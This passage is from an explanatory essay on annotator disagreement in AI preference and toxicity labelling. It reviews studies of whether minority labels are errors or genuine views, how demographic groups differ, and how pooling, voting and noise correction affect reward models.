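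Anonymous choices also hide how much people care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that it is impossible to learn the average reward across users from them. Say that 70% of people score the first reply 1 point higher than the second, while 30% score it 4 points lower. The first reply then wins 52% of the choices, even though its average score is half a point lower. (The average is meaningful only if one person's points are comparable with another's.)

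### Asking annotators for their reasons

Asking someone the same question again can show that their answer changed, but not why. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore asked annotators to explain their labels and later review the explanations. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves the matter open.

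Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a sentence to explain each, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. This produced 7,732 judgments. A label counted as an error, in a sense very close to a slip, if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation.

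Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. The 500 items received 878 distinct labels, of which 129 were errors. The remaining 749 still averaged 1.5 labels per item, so a large part of the disagreement did not come from errors. When the team removed the explanations that annotators had written but later rejected, agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

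Annotators judged their own explanations differently from their peers. In one item, the text stated that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged whether they could cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that this was false but later withdrew the explanation, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. More often, peers rejected explanations that their writers stood by. Writers or peers rejected 153 explanations for the label "leaves the matter open", but the writers still stood by 92 of them. A majority vote among peers would have deleted those 92 judgments.

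The study also tested how well unpopularity predicts error. When the team ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Unpopularity was therefore evidence of a mistake, but most of the unpopular labels had at least one annotator who stood by them. Methods that resemble confident learning did worse, with the best finding 24 errors in its top 100. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, found 46, and newer models might well find more.

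These results come from four trained annotators, including one of the researchers, and from one English reading task. Judging what a sentence implies also differs from saying which reply one prefers. A more serious problem for minority judgments is that the annotators read everyone's explanations before reviewing their own labels. Some may have withdrawn a label because they noticed a mistake, and others because three people had argued against it. Having annotators review their own labels first would help separate these two cases.

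An outsider can also judge whether minority labels are valid. The expert who found 69% of them valid in the study by Pandya and colleagues found 76% valid in 100 disputed posts from another sexism dataset. GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert in 87% of cases. This is weak confirmation, because GPT-3.5 was asked whether the minority label was valid and to give an explanation only if it was, which may have encouraged it to find one.

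Annotators in the second dataset had to choose a single category for each post, and most of the valid disagreements arose because several categories fitted. If a post contains both a slur and an aggressive attack, two annotators who choose different categories may agree completely about the post, and letting them choose both would remove the disagreement. So the higher figure also doesn't mean that 76% of dissenters in that dataset held a minority view. Sarcasm was a main cause of the labels that the expert rejected.

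### What developers would need for group error rates

The kinds of data differ in what they can reveal about a group that departs from the consensus.

| Data | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per person | The average preference on each pair | Whether a split comes from slips, camps or indifference |
| The same question twice | How much disagreement persists | Slips or indifference; why people differ |
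| A "no preference" option | How many have no preference | Whether the others waver or form camps |
| A choice among three replies | The mix of preferences, if the model holds | Who holds which preference |
| Explanations and a later review | Which labels annotators withdraw, and some reasons | Whether other people's arguments swayed them |

Repeating questions is a direct way to check a group's estimated error rate. In the invented pool, the correction method assigned group B an error rate of 26%. If random slips explained all of it, B's members would contradict themselves on $2 \times 0.26 \times 0.74 = 38\%$ of repeated pairs. They do so on 18%, the same as A's members, which implies a slip rate of 10% for both groups. Correcting B's labels with that rate removes the slips and keeps B's view, as it did for the pool as a whole.

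This is a reason to estimate slips by group, provided each annotator's answers are compared with their own second answers and not with the consensus. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. Twenty repeats are too few to estimate one person's rate reliably, since someone who contradicts themselves 18% of the time could easily score 10% or 25%. But 50 members of a group would supply 1,000 repeats, enough to estimate the group's average to within about 2.5 percentage points. On a task with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would cost an extra $250. A single average would still hide differences between topics, so developers would need enough repeats on subjects such as religion to estimate separate rates for them.

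But consistency can't show that two groups understood the question the same way. If secular annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and religious annotators take it to mean comforting, each group can still give the same answers every time. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may come from different readings of the task as well as from different values. A group-conditional reward makes sense if the groups differ in values, but if they interpret the question differently, developers should make it clearer.

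Developers could ask both groups which reply is more informative and which is more comforting. If the groups agree on both questions but still disagree about which reply is more helpful, they probably see the same qualities in the replies. They might attach different meanings to "helpful", or they might agree on its meaning and value comfort differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a technique from educational and psychological testing called differential item functioning. Researchers match people from different groups who answer related questions similarly, then look for questions on which the matched people still differ. The matching requires some questions that both groups interpret the same way. To find those, developers may have to ask annotators what they took each question to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest ten to twenty such interviews, which belong to their most expensive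 level of checking. That level adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation.

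## How far annotator groups differ on toxicity and harm

Checks that raise the cost of annotation by 50% are justified only if annotator groups differ enough. In the invented pool, the difference between groups is very large. On its contested pairs, the variance of the choices is $0.66 \times 0.34 = 0.224$, and the difference between the groups contributes $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.8^2 = 0.134$ of that, or 60%. Over all pairs, including those on which the groups agree, group membership accounts for 23% of the variation. Demographic groups differ much less in the main studies of toxicity and harm, in which people judge whether a text is offensive, toxic or unsafe.

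### Beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained harmless swearing. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

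The table shows how well different traits predict how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. Here $r$ is a correlation, and $d$ is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column converts each into a share of the variation between annotators. The shares overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Trait | Published effect | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
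| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender (women higher) | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Race (Black annotators higher) | d = 0.30 | 1% |

Black annotators gave these posts an average rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave them 3.59. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time. Race explains a low share of the variance in ratings partly because only 13% of the participants were Black, but the share would still be about 2% if the groups were equal in size.

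Black and white annotators did not differ significantly on the posts in African American English (d = 0.14), though with only about 80 Black participants, the study could have missed a modest gap. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also found no effect of annotators' race on these posts, but conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist. Earlier research found that crowdworkers over-flag the dialect, but estimating error rates by race might not identify the annotators responsible, because race is a different trait from speaking the dialect or disliking it.

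### Comparing whole pools of raters

In a larger experiment, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, 2022) gave the same 25,500 comments from news sites to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool supplied five ratings per comment.

The pools called comments toxic at nearly the same overall rate. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the control pool flagged 20% of comments, the LGBTQ pool would flag 20.7%. The control pool differed less from the African American pool, and that difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap was on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

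However, similar averages can hide disagreements that cancel out. The African American pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale on about 12% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so on almost the same share. The gaps went in both directions about equally often. Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with identical averages. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for using specialised pools on such comments, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because they chose two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, and 71% is only slightly above that.

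Some of the large gaps must also be due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings from two sets of five raters drawn from the same pool will differ by a point or more at least a tenth of the time.

Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, reanalysed these ratings in a way that allows for chance. They compared agreement between pools with agreement inside each pool, again with 0 as chance and 1 as perfect. Inside the pools, agreement on toxicity was only 0.20 for African American raters, 0.27 for LGBTQ raters and 0.24 for the control pool. Between the African American and control pools it was 0.18. Dividing the agreement between two pools by the geometric mean of their internal agreement gives

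$$\frac{0.184}{\sqrt{0.202 \times 0.240}} = 0.84$$

A value of 1 would mean that raters agree as much with members of the other pool as with members of their own. The other two pairs of pools scored 0.80 and 0.82. Raters from different pools disagreed only about 5% to 6% more than raters from the same pool, so most of the disagreement was among people who shared the trait.

To study disagreement about chatbots, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, far more ratings per item than usual. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Among racial groups, white raters agreed with one another most and multiracial raters least by two measures, but Latino raters agreed most by a third. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits influence safety judgments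 more than others, and say that more work is needed to tell sincere beliefs from rater error.

They did find a partial way to do so, by removing 19 raters who showed signs of careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These signs don't depend on whether a rater agrees with anyone else, unlike an error rate measured against a vote. The filter removed between 17% and 21% of the Asian, Black, multiracial and white raters, and none of the 22 Latino raters. By this measure, carelessness was about equally common in four of the five groups, which gives little reason to correct those four differently.

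The choice between expert and crowd labels as the standard mattered more. Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

### Outsiders err in both directions

Group differences should be easiest to find when the text is about the group. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group described (insiders) and three other people (outsiders) rated each post. All six judged whether the post would be toxic to that group, so the insiders' answers are a reasonable standard.

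Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Asian people, so they more often missed harm that insiders saw. They gave higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, where they more often saw harm that insiders did not. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were more balanced.

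Chance accounts for part of the 27.5%. If 30% of people in every group would call a post toxic, the majority votes of two three-person panels will differ 34% of the time. But chance wouldn't consistently lower outsiders' ratings of posts about one group and raise them for posts about three others.

No single error rate for outsiders can correct both patterns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders flag 70% of the harmful posts about Asian people and 10% of the harmless ones, but 90% of the harmful posts about women and 30% of the harmless ones. A "toxic" label from an outsider should then multiply the odds that a post is harmful by $0.7/0.1 = 7$ if the post is about Asian people and by $0.9/0.3 = 3$ if it is about women. An analyst who averages the two sets of rates will use $0.8/0.2 = 4$ for both, and so will give too little weight to outsiders' flags on anti-Asian posts and too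 much to their flags on posts that women find harmless.

Separate rates for each described group would fix this example, but disagreement also depends on a post's context. Suvarna's team used GPT-4o to add a preceding comment and a reply to many of the original machine-generated posts. This context reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders on posts about Asian and Black people and increased it on posts about the other six groups. A correction estimated on isolated posts could therefore be wrong for the same posts in a conversation.

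Suvarna and colleagues also trained classifiers on their data and scored each one on 669 held-out posts, using the insiders' labels as the correct answers. The best existing system they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 69.7% of the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 64.3% to 75.2% after training on insiders' labels. On posts with added context, it reached 74.5%, compared with 65.2% for the best existing systems.

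Most of this improvement didn't depend on whose labels the model learned from.

| Training labels for the Llama model | Accuracy against insiders' labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority of insiders and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Insiders' labels | 75.2% |

Outsiders' labels alone produced 8.0 of the 10.9 points. Switching from outsiders to insiders added the other 2.9 points, or about 19 posts in the test. Insiders' labels beat the pooled majority by 0.3 points, or two posts, which is well within the margin of error. But half the pool in this experiment was insiders, and an ordinary pool might contain very few.

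### Where offensive becomes hateful

Annotators can also agree that a text is bad but disagree about how bad it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that crowdworkers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, with three labels per post. Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. The paper interprets this as a sign that annotators draw the line between the two in different places, and argues that a majority vote silences those who differ from the majority.

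Annotators disagreed on 68% of the posts with an "offensive" majority, compared with 51% of hateful and 36% of normal ones. This pattern doesn't by itself show that annotators draw the line in different places, because "offensive" is the middle category and slips alone would produce some of the difference. Annotators who all drew the line in the same place but slipped to each neighbouring label 10% of the time would disagree on 49% of offensive posts and 27% of the others.

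The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels provide better evidence. Among pairs who chose different labels at this boundary, 73% highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. This overlap is evidence that both annotators read the post, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in choosing the label, and a post with a single slur leaves little else to highlight. The paper acknowledges that different thresholds can't be separated from noise with three annotators per post and no demographic data. The data also can't show whether the people outvoted at this boundary belong to any particular group.

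The paper also trained three classifiers. The one trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed, but on only 58% of the disputed ones. Training on the proportions of votes made no significant difference, and a model with a separate output for each annotator did worse on disputed posts, at 55%. The paper calls this a failure to recover the information that majority voting discards. However, it scored all three models against the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted a minority judgment would lose accuracy. The models' confidence is more informative. When wrong about a disputed post, the first classifier had an average confidence of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model with separate outputs. Training on majority labels had made the classifier overconfident about disputed posts.

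### Predicting a person from a group

Even a real difference between group averages is weak evidence about any one annotator. Inferring individual behavior from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose women in a pool flag 16% of comments on average and men flag 12%, much as in the Wikipedia data. Half the women might flag 4% and the other half 28%, while half the men flag 6% and the other half 18%. A randomly chosen man would then flag more comments than a randomly chosen woman half the time. Assigning every woman the group's rate of 16% would be wrong in every case, because each woman flags either 4% or 28%.

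In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans and a neural network with a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. The F1 score for women's labels was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. No difference for any group was statistically significant.

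Orlikowski and colleagues point out three limits of the test. It covered toxicity in general, and they expect groups to matter more for texts that mention those groups. It also looked at only one trait at a time. The network had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so group information was less useful.

The strongest statistical argument for group error rates concerns new annotators, whose own records are too short to use. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict individual ratings from 2,614 annotators. The ratings came from five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model saw either the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with the annotator's ID number.

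For annotators who also appeared in the training data, the four traits improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID number made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had never seen, the traits gave a negligible improvement over the text alone.

The small gain with familiar annotators arose because a combination of four traits can identify a person. The gains were largest for annotators with a unique combination, and there was no consistent gain for those with common combinations. The model had learned to recognise individuals from their profiles. The same could happen with group error rates, since in a small pool the rate for a narrowly defined group may just be the error rate of one or two people.

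Studies comparing language models with human annotators also find weak demographic effects. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) combined 219,359 labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. They examined what predicts whether a model's label matches a human's. Gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the predictors explain nothing. Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's sensitivity, the agreement within the annotator's group and the label itself raised this to 0.213.

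That comparison exaggerates how much better the other factors are. Alipour and colleagues calculated all of them from the labels, so they partly reflect the outcome by construction, while gender and ethnicity do not. The study also measures how people differ from a language model, and two groups could match the model equally often while disagreeing with each other. One demographic gap appeared in all five datasets: the models' labels correlated less with Black annotators' labels than with white annotators'. With the other factors held constant, the odds of a match were 11% lower for a Black annotator, which would reduce a 60% chance of matching to about 57%.

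Other results suggest that demographics matter more. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, found that annotators' gender, ethnicity and education helped a model predict how much they would disagree about a text. Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found that demographic traits predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did. *Beyond Demographics* found the opposite, and the reason for the conflict is still unclear. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, reported that four language models consistently diverged from certain demographic groups of annotators across content-moderation datasets. Consistent effects can still be small, but these results make it hard to argue that demographics are irrelevant. Most of the evidence for weak effects comes from annotators in the United States, and differences between countries could be larger.

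### Consequences for correction and protection

Group error rates are much less useful when group effects are weak. A group's average is a useful starting point only if members resemble one another more than they resemble everyone else. If group membership accounts for 1% of the variation in annotators' error rates, knowing a new annotator's group narrows the likely range for their error rate by about half a percent. If it accounted for 23%, the range would narrow by 12%. With enough labels from each person, an analyst would do better to estimate individual rates, as the 2025 study did with ID numbers.

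The same weakness affects attempts to protect minorities by recruiting or weighting annotators by demographic group. Suppose a developer raises Black annotators' share of the pool from 13% to 50% to give them more influence on the ratings of anti-Black posts. Given the averages Sap and colleagues found, the mean rating would rise by $0.37 \times 0.26 = 0.10$ points on the five-point scale. Choosing annotators for their beliefs would probably change the ratings more. But racist beliefs were the strongest predictor in that study, so the developer would first have to decide which beliefs deserve extra weight.

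Group membership matters more when the text is about the group, but Suvarna and colleagues warn that even then, a demographic group's average does not capture the range of views within it.

Even when groups differ only weakly, some of the remaining disagreement may reflect stable views rather than noise. People of the same race, age and gender may consistently disagree, like a strict and a lenient woman in the invented pool of comments. Individual error rates, like group error rates, would count the outvoted person's view as error. A demographic quota would not restore that view, because the people who share it are spread across every group. Developers could still find these people by repeating questions, which requires no demographic data.

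## How far groups differ on model responses, and what one reward model keeps

Reward models learn mostly from comparisons of chatbot replies, which leave more room for taste than toxicity labels do. But nationality explained little of the variation in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts, with four replies to each. The researchers selected one reply from each end of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular, and one from in between. The fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

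However, the comparison between countries excludes every case in which a participant picked the default reply, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. Countries therefore differed in how well the default suited people, although the cause could be values, style or translation. Zhang's team suggests that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. More divisive questions might show larger differences.

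*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) focuses on value-laden and controversial topics. Its 1,500 participants, who include census-representative samples from the UK and the US, talked to chatbots and rated the replies without guidelines on what makes a good one. But each prompt has only one annotator, so if religious participants gave lower ratings than secular ones, they could have different standards or could have asked harder questions. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected after their survey, partly avoids this problem because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. It also has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn what an individual prefers.

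In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how demographic groups differ in rating model replies. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. An uncensored language model wrote the replies, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

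Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating a reply toxic, so if 30% of women called a reply toxic, about 26% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of finding a reply emotionally aware, which would turn a 50% chance into 59%. Race made no measurable difference to toxicity ratings, and country made none to any of the five qualities. People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Their chance-corrected agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

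### What people disagree about

Much of the disagreement over replies has no obvious link to demographics. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the causes by hand, starting with 100 random examples of disagreement from each of two datasets. Annotators disagreed about how long a reply should be, how to organise it, whether a model should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better. Some replies suited users with a particular background or goal, and some choices depended on personal taste.

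An individual error rate would therefore also count a consistent preference for short replies as error, even if the people who share it belong to no particular demographic group.

### What pooling does without any correction

A noise-correction method should be judged against a pooled reward trained on the raw comparisons, which already combines majority and minority preferences by a particular rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2024, as Dong and colleagues summarise, that such a reward ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by its average share of the vote in head-to-head contests with the others. The result applies when annotators' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects their preferences but is missing from the data, such as their religion.

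If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by their observed win rates.

This order can differ from the order of average utility. Suppose annotators, 70% of them secular and 30% religious, compare three replies to the grieving user, and each always chooses the reply they value more.

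| Reply | Value to secular annotators | Value to religious annotators | Average value | Average win rate | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 3 | −3 | 1.2 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Neutral | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 0 |
| Religious | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 30% | −0.58 |

The pooled reward ranks the secular reply first, although that reply has the lowest average value of the three (again assuming that people's points are comparable). This happens without any annotator mistakes or noise correction. Secular annotators prefer the secular reply to the neutral one by only one point, while religious annotators prefer the neutral reply by five, but each comparison records only the winner. If the starting model is equally likely to give each reply, the finished model gives the secular one 53% of the time with $\tau = 1$ and 99.7% of the time with $\tau = 0.1$.

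The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose 55% of annotators rank the replies secular, neutral, religious, and the other 45% rank them neutral, religious, secular. The neutral reply gets 45% of the vote against the secular one and 100% against the religious one, for an average of 72.5%. The secular reply averages 55%, so the neutral reply ranks first. But if the religious reply is missing from the data, the secular reply wins with 55% of the vote against the neutral one.

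### Replies that annotators never see

Sampled replies often leave out traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a single model in the usual way, at least one expressed such values in only 15% of cases, averaged over 21 models. Asking a model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

The team then tested whether training could teach a model a chosen set of values, such as traditional ones. They used prompts from PRISM, with GPT-4o as a simulated annotator that always chose the reply closer to those values. GPT-4o also compared each fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Models trained on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, did little better than chance, while those trained on the more diverse replies won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the simulated annotator had only one goal, neither pooling nor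 noise correction could have caused the failure with the original replies. A minority's preferred reply can therefore be lost before labelling begins, and a developer who later found it missing from the reward might wrongly blame the noise correction.

### Votes, averages and complete ratings

Ali and colleagues also tested the effects of combining real people's ratings. They turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used each to fine-tune seven small language models by direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1.

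| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote did, a difference of 0.084. Training the models on women's ratings instead of men's had a smaller effect, lowering toxicity by 0.035.

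Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, although it leaves one label per item and doesn't record who dissented. It does preserve some information about degree. Voting was also weak in this setup because items had about three raters on a five-point scale. All the raters could easily give different answers, and the team then broke the tie at random. This may explain why voting did hardly better than picking one rater. The unanimous set was also small, because raters disagreed on about 85% of items.

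More importantly, the experiment measured how toxic the models became, not whose preferences they learned. GPT-4o-mini could rate a model as less toxic even if the model had moved away from what a minority of raters wanted.

### When several replies are acceptable

Forced comparisons also hide cases where people would accept either reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so either year can be an acceptable answer. The team asked 20 Malaysians to mark replies as acceptable or not, with three replies to each of 107 prompts and three participants judging each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies had majority support.

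Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people judge replies from different cultural and historical viewpoints, and some participants' written reasons support that interpretation. The 79% figure does not support it, because participants accepted 65% of all replies. If every judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. Participants often found several replies acceptable, but this pattern would look much the same if all 20 shared one outlook.

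The study examined what is lost if developers keep only the most accepted reply, and did not train a reward model. Keeping only one reply is harsher than using a pooled reward model, which scores every reply and will give similar scores to two that are almost equally popular. The less popular one is lost only if developers discard it before training or optimise strongly against the reward.

### Whose opinions finished reward models reflect

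Real reward models match some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses seven publicly available models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. It converts each model's scores into probabilities and compares them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. The ranking of groups by how closely the models matched them was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also found that prompting the models to adopt a group's perspective did not overcome these biases.

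Pooling is only one possible explanation. The models started from different language models and learned from different preference data, and either could have favoured some groups. The method may also contribute, because a reward model that gives all the answers to a question similar scores will have nearly even probabilities and will best match groups whose own answers are evenly spread. Several models could then produce similar rankings of the groups without having learned anyone's opinions.

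### Passing on the whole pool and failing in one group

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, but checking a model against the whole pool of annotators can hide a poor fit with one group. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures agreement again. By default, the model passes if there is good evidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

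The team applied the test to chatbot conversations from DICES, which raters had judged for safety. Four language models passed on the whole pool of raters when each used its best prompt. The team then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latino raters.

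These labels come from real people, but DICES has only about two dozen Latino raters, who may not be typical. The three failures are not independent evidence, since all three models were tested against the same human labels. Omar and colleagues show more clearly how the pooled test can mislead. They simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

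### How much each step removes

With the invented pool, we can separate the effects of pooling, filtering and noise correction. On the pool's contested pairs, a reward model trained only on group B's choices would give B's preferred reply a probability of 90%. The table shows how much of that 90% remains if five random members of the whole pool rate each contested pair.

| What developers train on | Share of labels for B's preferred reply |
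|---|---|
| All five choices | 34% |
| The majority's choice | 22% |
| A vote weighted by group error rates | 7% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 3.5% |

Pooling causes the largest drop, from 90% to 34%. But B makes up 30% of the pool, so the raw comparisons still represent its view roughly in proportion to its numbers. The other three methods reduce it to below that share. Voting removes another 12 percentage points, and the group weights remove 15 more. Of the three, filtering for unanimity lowers it the most, even though it estimates no error rates. It also discards 87% of the contested pairs, compared with 41% of the pairs on which the groups agree, so the reward model is trained on fewer examples of the dispute.

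If $\tau = 1$, the finished model also gives B's reply in these shares of its responses. With $\tau = 0.1$, even a model trained on all the raw choices gives B's reply only about once in 760 responses, so dropping noise correction would help B very little.

These figures are calculated for an unusually divided pool. The demographic gaps that Ali and colleagues measured in real ratings are much smaller. If 30% of women and 26% of men call a reply toxic, a single model trained on equal numbers of both would predict 28%, two points off for each group. Pooling would cause larger errors where individuals hold strong, stable views that don't correspond to their demographic group.

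A direct test of correction on real data would have to keep the candidate replies and the strength of optimisation fixed and compare predicted probabilities. In the invented pool, a reward model trained on any row of the table ranks A's reply first on contested pairs, so it correctly predicts 74% of B's choices in every case. Counting only correct predictions would therefore show no harm to B from the correction.

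## Whether rewards that depend on the group do better

A chatbot could give the grieving user a religious reply if the user is religious and a secular one if not. Neither group would then need to outvote the other, and nobody would have to count either group's choices as errors. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues more generally that developers who combine everyone's preferences into one reward train the model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% want caveats, the model will always be too blunt for the same 40%. Gârbacea wants developers to treat such disagreement as information and train models that adapt to each person.

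Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning it helps some users and makes none worse off. That is plausible for tone, length and technical depth, where one user's reply doesn't affect anyone else's. It can't be true of decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether a moderation filter removes a post. Gârbacea also concedes that personalised models could create filter bubbles, manipulate people or lock in their current values. Gârbacea would keep universal safety limits, and developers still need shared labels to set them.

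### Predicting each annotator

The most detailed methods predict what each annotator would answer. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained one model to predict how offensive a given annotator would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4, and another to identify the group that the text might harm. Together, the two models predict how members of that group would rate the text, even if most annotators don't belong to it.

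The first model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.88 points on average when it used only the text. Adding either the annotator's demographic traits or their answers to a short survey about their experiences online reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. Developers may therefore be able to learn a good deal about annotators' views without asking about race or sexual orientation. However, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so the model may have learned to recognise individuals, as Orlikowski and colleagues found with four demographic traits. Adding an ID number made predictions worse, which counts against this explanation, but Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model made poor use of ID numbers.

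Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also predicts individual judgments. An evaluator chooses the demographic make-up of a jury, and the system returns the predicted votes and a verdict. In the invented pool, a jury with seven members of group A and five of group B would probably choose A's preferred reply on a contested pair, and reversing those numbers would probably change the verdict to B's. The evaluator has to state explicitly how much each group counts. Fleisig and colleagues object that evaluators may pick a jury that confirms their own opinion.

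Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built groups into the network itself. Their model is a mixture of experts, a network with several subnetworks that each handle only some inputs. It works in three steps:

1. Combine the encoded text with learned representations of the annotator and the annotator's demographic traits.
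2. Score every expert for this combination and select the best two or three.
3. Predict the rating from the selected experts' outputs, weighted by their scores.

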